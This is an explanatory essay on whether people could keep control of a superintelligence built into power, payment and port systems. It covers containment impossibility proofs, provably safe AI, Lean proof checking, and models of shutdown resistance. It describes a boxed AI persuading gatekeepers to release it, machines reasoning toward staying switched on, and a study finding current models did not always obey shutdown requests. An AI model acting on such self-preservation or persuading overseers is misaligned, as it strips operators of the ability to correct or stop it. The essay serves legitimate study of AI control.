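# Whether humans could keep control of a superintelligence built into intelligent infrastructure

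## What control would mean, and who thinks it possible

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Intelligent infrastructure means power, communications, transport, finance and similar services in which connected AI systems sense conditions and make decisions. Writers have worried about superintelligence since the 1960s, and engineers are already building the infrastructure. If an AI far more capable than any person came to run the grid, the payment system and the ports, could people still direct, correct and switch it off? Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies give opposite answers, partly because they mean different things by "control".

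### The machine and the services it would run

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the standard definition of superintelligence in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect far better than people at virtually everything they care to think about. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but is hopeless at running a company does not qualify. A machine could be brilliant and still wait for instructions, so the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that presses for limits on AI, expects that a system with all three at or above top human level could replace people outright.

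Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought "intelligent infrastructure" into the AI debate with a 2018 essay. Jordan used the term for a web of computation, data and physical things that surrounds and serves people. The Computing Community Consortium (2018) reported Jordan's complaint that public talk about AI was blinding people to the challenges such systems would bring.

The term has since acquired an industrial meaning. The World Economic Forum's *Intelligent Infrastructure* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary digital infrastructure, where AI is added as a set of separate tools and people lead the decisions. In intelligent infrastructure, AI becomes a "governing orchestration layer" that coordinates the whole, and decisions are "semi-autonomous within guardrails". The examples fall short of this definition, because they mostly give people better information. France's grid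 operator Enedis has installed 37.6 million smart meters, and a hundred Indian cities run command centres that pool data on traffic, utilities and public safety.

Suppose a coastal region built AI into all its infrastructure. One AI balances the power grid by forecasting demand, setting the output of generators and switching lines on and off. Another runs the payment network, screening transfers for fraud and moving money between banks to settle their debts. A third runs the port, where it assigns berths, drives the cranes and calls in the trucks. These systems exchange signals all day. On a cold evening, the port delays charging its vehicles because the grid is short of power. A container leaves the yard once the payment network confirms that the importer has paid the duty, and the payment network's data centres draw power from the grid. Nobody has built such a region, but it is a useful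 example for testing definitions of control.

### Two accounts of control

Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". It lists five properties that meaningful human control requires. For a power grid, these would mean roughly that engineers could follow what the system is doing and why (comprehensibility) and change what it aims at, say from lowest cost to fewest blackouts (goal modification). They could also rule out some actions altogether, such as cutting power to hospitals (behavioural boundaries), reverse a particular decision (decision override), and turn the system off (emergency shutdown).

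Everything in that list except comprehensibility is a power to act. Together these powers make up control, which is people's ability to set a system's goals, limit its actions, override its decisions and stop it. People need comprehensibility to use those powers sensibly. It is part of oversight, the watching and judging of a system's actions that control requires. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI that people trust.

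Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin from the other end, with people and their purposes. Their complaint is that the literature on losing control rarely says what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Nobody controls a lottery win either, because an honest player cannot bring one about reliably. On this account someone who sets goals needs four things:

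1. The ability to set goals and to reset them. A port that cannot abandon a schedule after a storm has lost some control even if every crane works.
2. A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, over and over. The decision-maker also needs a good model of whatever it acts on, a condition that Chin and colleagues take from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.
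3. Requisite variety, Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. A heating system too weak for a blizzard fails this test. So does a powerful one that reads the thermometer once a year.
4. Goal alignment between the parts and the whole. Two goals align when pursuing one helps to achieve the other. A delivery company can live with a driver who dreams of playing the guitar, so long as the parcels arrive.

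The requirements can conflict. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (effective variety), and only effective variety counts towards control. Rules that keep a subordinate system compliant usually reduce its effective variety. For example, a rule that the grid AI may never disconnect a district without permission keeps the AI closer to its operators' wishes, but also removes a response the grid might need within seconds during a storm.

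They define control using a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) equal "yes" when goal *g* is plausible and system *s* can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control *of goal g* if they have some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. No one ever has control of everything, and someone in control of *g* may not be in control of another goal *h*, even if *h* is part of *g*. A government might be fully in control of keeping hospitals lit but have no control over the price of electricity. The question "Has humanity lost control?" is therefore too vague until someone specifies who is meant and which goal.

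### Alignment, and the food supply

An AI is aligned if what it pursues matches what people want of it, whether or not they can control it. A grid AI that kept every home warm but ignored all attempts to override it would be aligned, at least for the moment, and out of control. One with a bad objective could still be under control if operators caught its mistakes and stopped it each time.

Bostrom's term "control problem" covers both restraining a superintelligence and giving it the right aims, which makes the two harder to tell apart. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarises the problem as one in which a principal, humanity, wants an agent, the superintelligence, to act in humanity's interests. Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it the right aims beforehand. Daniel Dewey's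 definition, reproduced in Conn's *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (2015), is broader still and includes all understanding and management of the risks from superintelligent systems. Somebody who says that control is solvable may therefore mean that people could restrain the machine, or only that they could build one they would not need to restrain.

For infrastructure, a further distinction between controlling the AI and controlling outcomes may matter more. Chin and colleagues observe that most writers worry about losing control of the AI, while people ultimately care about things like a reliable supply of food. Keeping one does not guarantee the other. A country might be able to switch off the system that schedules its food deliveries but go hungry if it did, or it might keep its shops full through a system that nobody fully controls. People can also lose control without any machine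 gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, and AI agents that inadvertently brought down Amazon cloud services while working on their code.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the point to institutions. The people responsible need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or constrain what is happening. An organisation may have the legal authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. It then lacks a manual fallback, which is the tested ability to run the service by hand or with simple equipment when the automation is off. The same analysis accepts that limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide some of the control without human approval of every action, provided that they still constrain the system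 when conditions change.

### From a sealed box to a power grid

The older debate had little to do with infrastructure. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, still uses this idea to explain why AI progress would not stop at the human level. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later argument is about that condition.

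Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" that it would be impractical to lock a superintelligent machine up and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. A machine that thought vastly faster than the people confining it would sooner or later come up with advice that, once followed, set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tested the idea on people. According to the Museum of Synthetic Voices, an online exhibit, Yudkowsky played the boxed AI in a text chat, and a "Gatekeeper" had only to keep refusing to release it. Some gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so the experiment shows that one person could persuade a few others but is weak evidence about machines. Bostrom's 2014 book then turned these scattered worries into a research subject, with "boxing" as one of several methods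 of capability control.

Building an AI into infrastructure removes a safeguard that boxing provides. A boxed AI can only communicate, so it has to persuade someone before it can affect the world. An AI that runs infrastructure can operate switches, cranes and bank transfers from its first day, because its owners had to give it that access to get any use out of it.

Dependence on the AI would also make it harder to refuse. Nobody in Yudkowsky's experiment needed anything from the AI, so they lost nothing by refusing. A port's customers need their goods, and a few years after the last human crane scheduler retires, the port may have nobody who can do the job. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes this point in a heading, "control is not taken; it is given away". Speed matters too. A gatekeeper may take all afternoon to reply, but a grid that has lost a power station may need a response before anyone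 has read the alarm.

The number of connected parts is perhaps the least familiar difference. A boxed AI has a single connection to the outside, while the systems in the imagined region depend on one another. Stopping the payment AI also stops containers from leaving the port, which leads to electricity demand that the grid AI did not forecast. No single switch stops the whole system, and possibly nobody understands all of it, since different companies built the pieces. However, engineers can cap what passes through each connection, and the equipment has physical limits, such as the most a crane's motor can lift. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much those limits would help against a superintelligence.

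### The pessimists and the optimists

Pessimists argue that a weaker party cannot keep control of a stronger one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds the strongest version of this view, that no method would let people fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects similar statements from others, including the remark that humans control tigers by being smarter rather than stronger, and so might give up control if they are no longer the smartest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a grimmer but conditional forecast. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to pursue the wrong goals, so that building it with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction, though an aggressive enough policy response could still prevent that. Aguirre argues that people trying to control a superintelligence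 would face a faster and better strategist, that even a well-meaning one would outrun its supervisors as a fast company outruns a slow chief executive, and that competition pushes companies and states to hand over authority anyway. Aguirre thinks control may be possible in theory, through formally verified systems that developers extend very gradually, but that it would take a near-complete reversal of present practice.

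Optimists argue that a superintelligence would not necessarily overpower the people it outthinks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology and distinguish intelligence from power, since the people who deploy a system decide what it is allowed to access. They would rely on methods that engineers already use with dangerous equipment, such as minimal permissions, circuit breakers, audits and monitoring. An approval point, a step that cannot go ahead until someone outside the system authorizes it, is a similar safeguard. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that superintelligence need not be a single mind. Society could get superintelligent abilities from many bounded services, each with its own task, without ever combining them into one agent with long-range plans. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of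 the neural networks behind modern AI, sees no reason why intelligence should bring a wish to dominate, and expects designers to build in objectives and guardrails that the machine cannot escape. Security engineers at RAND, an American research institute, treat superintelligence as a problem of practical safeguards, in which the defender can be less intelligent than the system as long as the barriers hold.

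These camps do not always have the same kind of AI in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, and only adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without acquiring radically new capabilities, so they can be relaxed about control partly because they do not expect AI that is so hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this view. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" are also optimistic about control, which is stranger because they expect overwhelmingly powerful AI soon. They assume that whoever builds it first will be able to command it, so they want to be first.

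### What company leaders said in late 2026

Company leaders promised in the autumn of 2026 that people would stay in charge. Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reported Satya Nadella's version in September. At the start of November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. O’Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, a personal blog post, called this incoherent. O’Shei argued that AI already influences which work earns a reward, and that a developer who declines to use coding tools will lose the job to colleagues who use them. This argument about dependence applies to a port or a bank at least as well as to a programmer.

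Later that month the leaders argued over who believed what. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Elon Musk repeated an old prediction that humans would become something like pet Labradors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

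Infrastructure makes that line hard to draw. According to Mills, Amodei said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and a power grid is surely one of those cases. A system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage is completing a technical task, but it is also making a decision that most people would call political.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested measure is perplexity,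 which is how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. The scheme also assumes that how well safeguards work at one level is evidence of how well they will work at the next. *Who Can Say No?* reports that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly has warned against this assumption, because being able to prevent a critical incident now offers no assurance of keeping control over more capable systems.

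## Proofs about containing and verifying a superintelligent program

A mathematical proof about control would not have to rest on experience with weaker systems, because a theorem that holds for every program also holds for a superintelligence. Some pessimists have published proofs that containment or full control is impossible. Other researchers want to require powerful AI systems to supply a proof of safety before anyone lets them act. These two lines of work conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

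### The halting problem and the harm checker

Some programs finish, such as one that adds up a column of figures, while others run forever, such as one that counts upwards with no stopping point. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can sort all programs into these two groups, a task computer scientists call the halting problem.

Suppose there were a program H that could always correctly determine whether any given program would finish on any given input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text. Contrary loops forever if H answers "finishes" and stops if H answers "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

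Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They concede a lot at the start, since they suppose that somebody has already written a perfect definition of harm in code. Let R be the machine's program and D its input, which for a superintelligence includes the state of the world. People would like a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. A second function would then block the run or allow it. The proof goes like this:

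1. Assume that Harm exists and is right about every program and input.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. T has no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, once that finishes, does something harmful. On a power grid, it might open every circuit breaker in January.
4. HaltHarm does harm if T finishes, and only then. If T runs forever, the harmful step never comes.
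5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. It returns "true" exactly when T finishes on I.
6. T and I could have been anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, and therefore Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, a more general result, establishes that no general test can determine whether a program behaves in a given way, for any behavior that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this also rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

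The theorem is about all programs, while a superintelligence is only one. The paper extends the result to this single program by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program it receives as data and can take at least one harmful action. Deciding whether such a machine will do harm on a given input is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.

### What the theorem leaves open

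The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program, and engineers can choose which programs they use. Consider a controller that reads a frequency meter, multiplies the error by a constant and adjusts a generator. It cannot run arbitrary code, and a checker can establish what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs and inputs such as train scheduling. They argue that people want a superintelligence to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that such restrictions would make it useless for those problems. That may be true, but balancing a grid is much more like scheduling trains. Their argument is stronger for a single system that plans for the grid, the port and the banks together.

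Engineers can also decide what happens when a checker cannot determine whether a program is safe. The paper counts a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks the harmful runs and allows all the others. Without the requirement to allow harmless runs, the problem would be easy, because a checker could block everything. A more useful checker would search for a safety proof for an hour and refuse the program if it found none. The theorem implies that any such cautious checker must refuse some harmless programs. This is a drawback, as with any rule that narrows a controller's responses, and it is unclear how serious it would be for a superintelligence. A watchdog timer is a cruder safeguard. It can cut a controller off after ten milliseconds, so nobody has to predict whether the controller would have finished.

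Real computers also have finite memory, unlike Turing's theoretical machines. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. So in principle one can run it for 2ⁿ steps, and if it has not stopped by then, it never will. In practice, this would take far too long. Three hundred bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has tens of billions of bits. Even tiny programs can run for a very long time before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

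The further claim that a harm checker must simulate the program it examines is less convincing. A loop that counts down from N to zero stops for every whole number N, and a one-line proof shows this without running the loop. Proofs can cover infinitely many cases, which is why people who build safety-critical software use them.

### Four ways to stop a car

Roman Yampolskiy intends his argument to hold for any design of superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger asks it to stop. The last column of the table below extends the example to a grid.

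| Kind of control | The car | A grid AI that an operator tells to reduce the load |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Disconnects the nearest district |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Disconnects customers who can safely wait |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop | Infers that the operator is worried about an overheating line and reroutes the power |
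| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at the gym, because exercise would do the passenger good | Decides how much electricity the region ought to use |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. If an AI is ordered to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying, and if it disobeys, it also fails to follow the order. Delegated control fails because the AI is in charge. Here Yampolskiy mainly criticizes Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should carry out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would not be us, so nobody alive today would be in control. Implicit and aligned control lie between explicit and delegated control, and trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. Yampolskiy concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

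The paradox of the order "Disobey!" is sound but has very little to do with intelligence. It applies equally to a soldier or a voice-operated thermostat, because no agent can comply with every order someone might give. A designer can avoid it by limiting the orders a system accepts. If a grid controller accepted only a target frequency, a list of lines to open and a stop signal, operators could not send it "Disobey!", and they don't need contradictory commands to supply electricity.

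Yampolskiy has a better point about obedience and safety. Operators can order something disastrous by mistake or out of malice. A controller that complies is unsafe, and one that refuses has overruled a human. Utilities already live with a mild form of this: a protective relay will disconnect an overloaded line whatever the operator wants, and hardly anyone thinks that the utility has thereby lost control of the grid. Yampolskiy would reply that partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible. Yet the paper also accepts that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial at limited risk. That is close to what many optimists want. (Whether a machine would go along with being switched off is a separate question about its incentives, with theorems of its own.)

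Yampolskiy quotes an argument from another writer that is harder to dismiss. Even if somebody builds an AI and proves it safe, anyone who gets a copy can remove the safe behaviour and distribute the result, or a rival can build an equally capable AI with no proof. Verifying the grid's own AI would therefore not stop somebody else's AI from attacking the grid.

### Making the machine supply the proof

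In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, propose chips, laboratories and critical infrastructure that run only programs with a valid proof of safety. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, in which software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical actions through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with formal rules before it takes place.

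People would still write the specification, with AI help. AI could discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof, but it could not write the proof-checker. The scheme relies on proofs being vastly easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but one checker for a standard system of mathematics is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the deployed program would usually not be a neural network, because neural networks are too messy inside to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is probably the most speculative step.

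"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title on the finiteness of computers. If a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that sequence. The logic is valid, but a proof can exist without anyone having found it. A system could be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety were too long to write down. It could also have a flaw that no physically possible search would find. The argument is therefore a good reason to want proofs, but a weaker reason to think that nothing else could work.

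The more general version of the programme came a year later from a group that included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
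- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification *relative to the world model*.

The guarantee can be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where ordinary testing scores 1 or 2 and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. People don't need to understand the AI as long as the verifier can check its output. In the coastal region, a superintelligent planner could propose switching plans to a small verified gate in front of the circuit breakers. The gate would pass on only the plans that came with a valid proof, regardless of the planner's motives.

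In 2023, AI clearly could not produce proofs on anything like the necessary scale, though that gap has since mostly closed. Tegmark and Omohundro's best example at the time was a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one standard collection.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No human could read it in a reasonable time. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, before mathematicians had worked out what its new ideas were.

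The proof was verified through four checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several proof-checkers accepted a copy of the proof exported as an inert file, so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them.

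*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of the exported proof as about 62 gigabytes, while the statement it proves takes up two lines. The fastest checker finished in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. These checks are a clear counterexample to the claim that a weaker party can never check the work of a stronger one.

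One remaining risk is that the checker itself could be wrong. In July 2026 a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about numbers, passed Lean's official checker and an outdated copy of a second one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs. A critical blog post, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), compared relying on a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed. The postmortem gives a partial answer, reporting that a bug hunt with an OpenAI cybersecurity model found more bugs in the official checker and that the second checker caught all of them.

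By October, Lean came with a better checker, con-leche, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). It has a proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, which breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI must not write the checker. The breach matters less because Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche and accepted the Riemann proof too. Con-leche is also a small but real example of AI writing proof-carrying software. It could still fail through a bug in the compiler that turns its code into a working program, so the Lean team made a second version in another language.

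Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. He also counts 36 proof checkers in Lean's public test collection in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). To get a false certificate accepted, a superintelligence would have to fool every checker its overseers used, which seems very hard if they used a dozen and kept them up to date.

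The other weak point is the statement being proved, which is more worrying for infrastructure. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly, but of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In another project, a machine-checked classification of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

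A definition of a safe power grid would be closer in length to those 5,600 lines than to the two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Some questions, such as whether a twenty-year investment plan is wise, could not be stated formally, and people would have to rely on human or AI judges to answer them.

### A proof about a power grid

Suppose the coastal region wants a guarantee about frequency. Its grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, the remaining spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. To a first approximation, engineers calculate the initial rate of change as

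df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is generation minus demand, S is the capacity of the connected generators, and H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Let S be 10,000 megawatts (MW) and H be 4 seconds. If the largest station fails and takes 800 MW with it, the frequency falls by 50 × 800 / (2 × 4 × 10,000) = 0.5 Hz per second.

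The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49 and 51 Hz. The controller commands a bank of batteries that can supply or absorb 800 MW within one second. If the frequency is at least 49.9 Hz when the station fails, it falls no lower than 49.4 Hz before the batteries restore the balance. A verifier can prove that for every starting frequency between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz, and every sudden surplus or shortage of up to 800 MW, the frequency stays within the limits. The proof covers infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do, and it holds even if a superintelligence wrote the controller and no engineer understands the code.

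Now suppose solar farms replace half the turbines. Ordinary solar panels have no heavy rotor, so H falls to 2 seconds. Losing the same station now pulls the frequency down by 1 Hz per second, and the frequency reaches 48.9 Hz before the batteries can compensate. The proof still passes every checker because it is valid for the old grid, but it doesn't apply to the new one. It also wouldn't apply if two stations failed together or a battery reported more charge than it held.

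Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this minimum is 92% over a day and about 7% over a month. A real grid would survive most of the moments when its model was slightly off, but a minimum of 7% is too low to count as a guarantee. Part of the remedy is to keep checking the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car does this with monitors that switch to a backup with a smaller set of core rules when the assumptions no longer hold. Grid operators could likewise measure inertia continuously and limit the output of the largest station when inertia fell.

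The formula may make a system with a superintelligent planner look safer than it is, because ε would presumably be estimated from past operation with an earlier planner. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the cheapest will tend to pick ones whose risks the model underestimates, even if it has no bad intentions, so it will run into the model's errors more often than the earlier planner did.

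Omissions from the specification are a different problem. Under a rule about frequency alone, the easiest response to a shortage might be to cut off the same district every time. The proof would still succeed, because the specification contains nothing about customers. Even with an added rule that hospitals must stay connected, the controller may cut off the pumping station that supplies them with water. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it governs is good at planning. They also suggest ranking the rules. If no controller could save both the frequency and the hospitals after a double failure, attempting a proof could reveal this months in advance, and people could decide which rule to rank first.

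Critics of the whole approach say that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions that could be wrong, but they at least write theirs down. Both replies seem fair, although they make "guaranteed" a rather strong word. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This does not follow so easily, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit, and because an attacker needs to understand only one route to disaster, while the defender's model has to cover all of them.

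Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys, but they admit that attackers could use this to disable the device. That may be acceptable in a data centre, but at a substation, an attacker who could not forge any commands might still leave operators without a controller when power is most needed.

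People are the hardest part of the world to model. Instead of predicting what a person will do, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model that lists everything the person might do, with a verifier that must prove safety for each possibility. This works well for an operator who has only three buttons to press. But if the list includes the operator disconnecting the gate after reading a persuasive message, the verifier will not be able to prove safety. If the list omits that action, the proof does not cover persuasion, which worked on Yudkowsky's gatekeepers.

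## Models of whether a machine would accept being switched off

Decision theorists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models of whether a machine would try to talk an operator out of disconnecting it. The answer depends on what the machine would gain by staying on. In these models, a machine "wants" or "prefers" whatever it reliably chooses, so the models don't depend on whether machines have feelings.

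### Why a chess robot would protect itself

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, though some members of lecture audiences have angrily disputed it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is more general. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes it as the claim that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Staying on is an obvious candidate for such an aim. For example, a grid AI whose only goal was cheap electricity would have a reason to stop its operators from replacing it with a system that ran the grid at higher cost.

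*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview in which Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that an AI will not resist being switched off unless people explicitly program it to preserve itself. LeCun is right that machines don't inherit a survival instinct, but Omohundro's robot doesn't need one, because the goal of playing chess is enough to make it resist. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models responded to shutdown requests and found that they mostly obeyed, but none obeyed in every scenario.

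Other critics accept the logic but ask how much follows from it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and works out which choices would tend to serve them. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards choices that preserve the agent's current desires. These biases are much weaker than a rule about what nearly every agent will do. Leaving less to chance also isn't the same as staying on, since a machine that is off is very predictable. The bias towards preserving desires is more worrying for control, because it would give an AI a reason to resist retraining. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

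Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals. Staying on might help the grid AI cut costs, but if it also cares about its operators' wishes, nobody can predict its choice without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. The argument is even harder to make for the cases pessimists fear most, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an AI might have.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a theorem that seems to give the odds that a trained AI would avoid being shut down. They assume that training settles what the AI does in the situations it has visited and leaves everything else open, so that all the sets of values that fit the training are equally likely. The theorem concerns a new situation, where the AI can shut down or carry on towards a state that it can return to again and again. For any set of values under which it would shut down, swapping the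 value of being off with the value of that other state produces a set under which a patient enough AI would carry on. The swapped values fit the training just as well. Each additional state of this kind allows another swap, so when there are many such states, only a small minority of the values that fit the training favour shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these values are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because albinos are new to them, and current AI models also carry lessons over to new cases. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. This seems right, but it leaves open how well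 a lesson about accepting shutdown would carry over to an AI that runs a grid.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a machine that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine moves first. It can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

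Suppose that the grid AI has a plan to dim a district's streetlights so that the port can keep working. It thinks the plan is worth +10 to the region with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, because it doesn't know how much people mind dark streets. Its operator does know. The AI's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an operator who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

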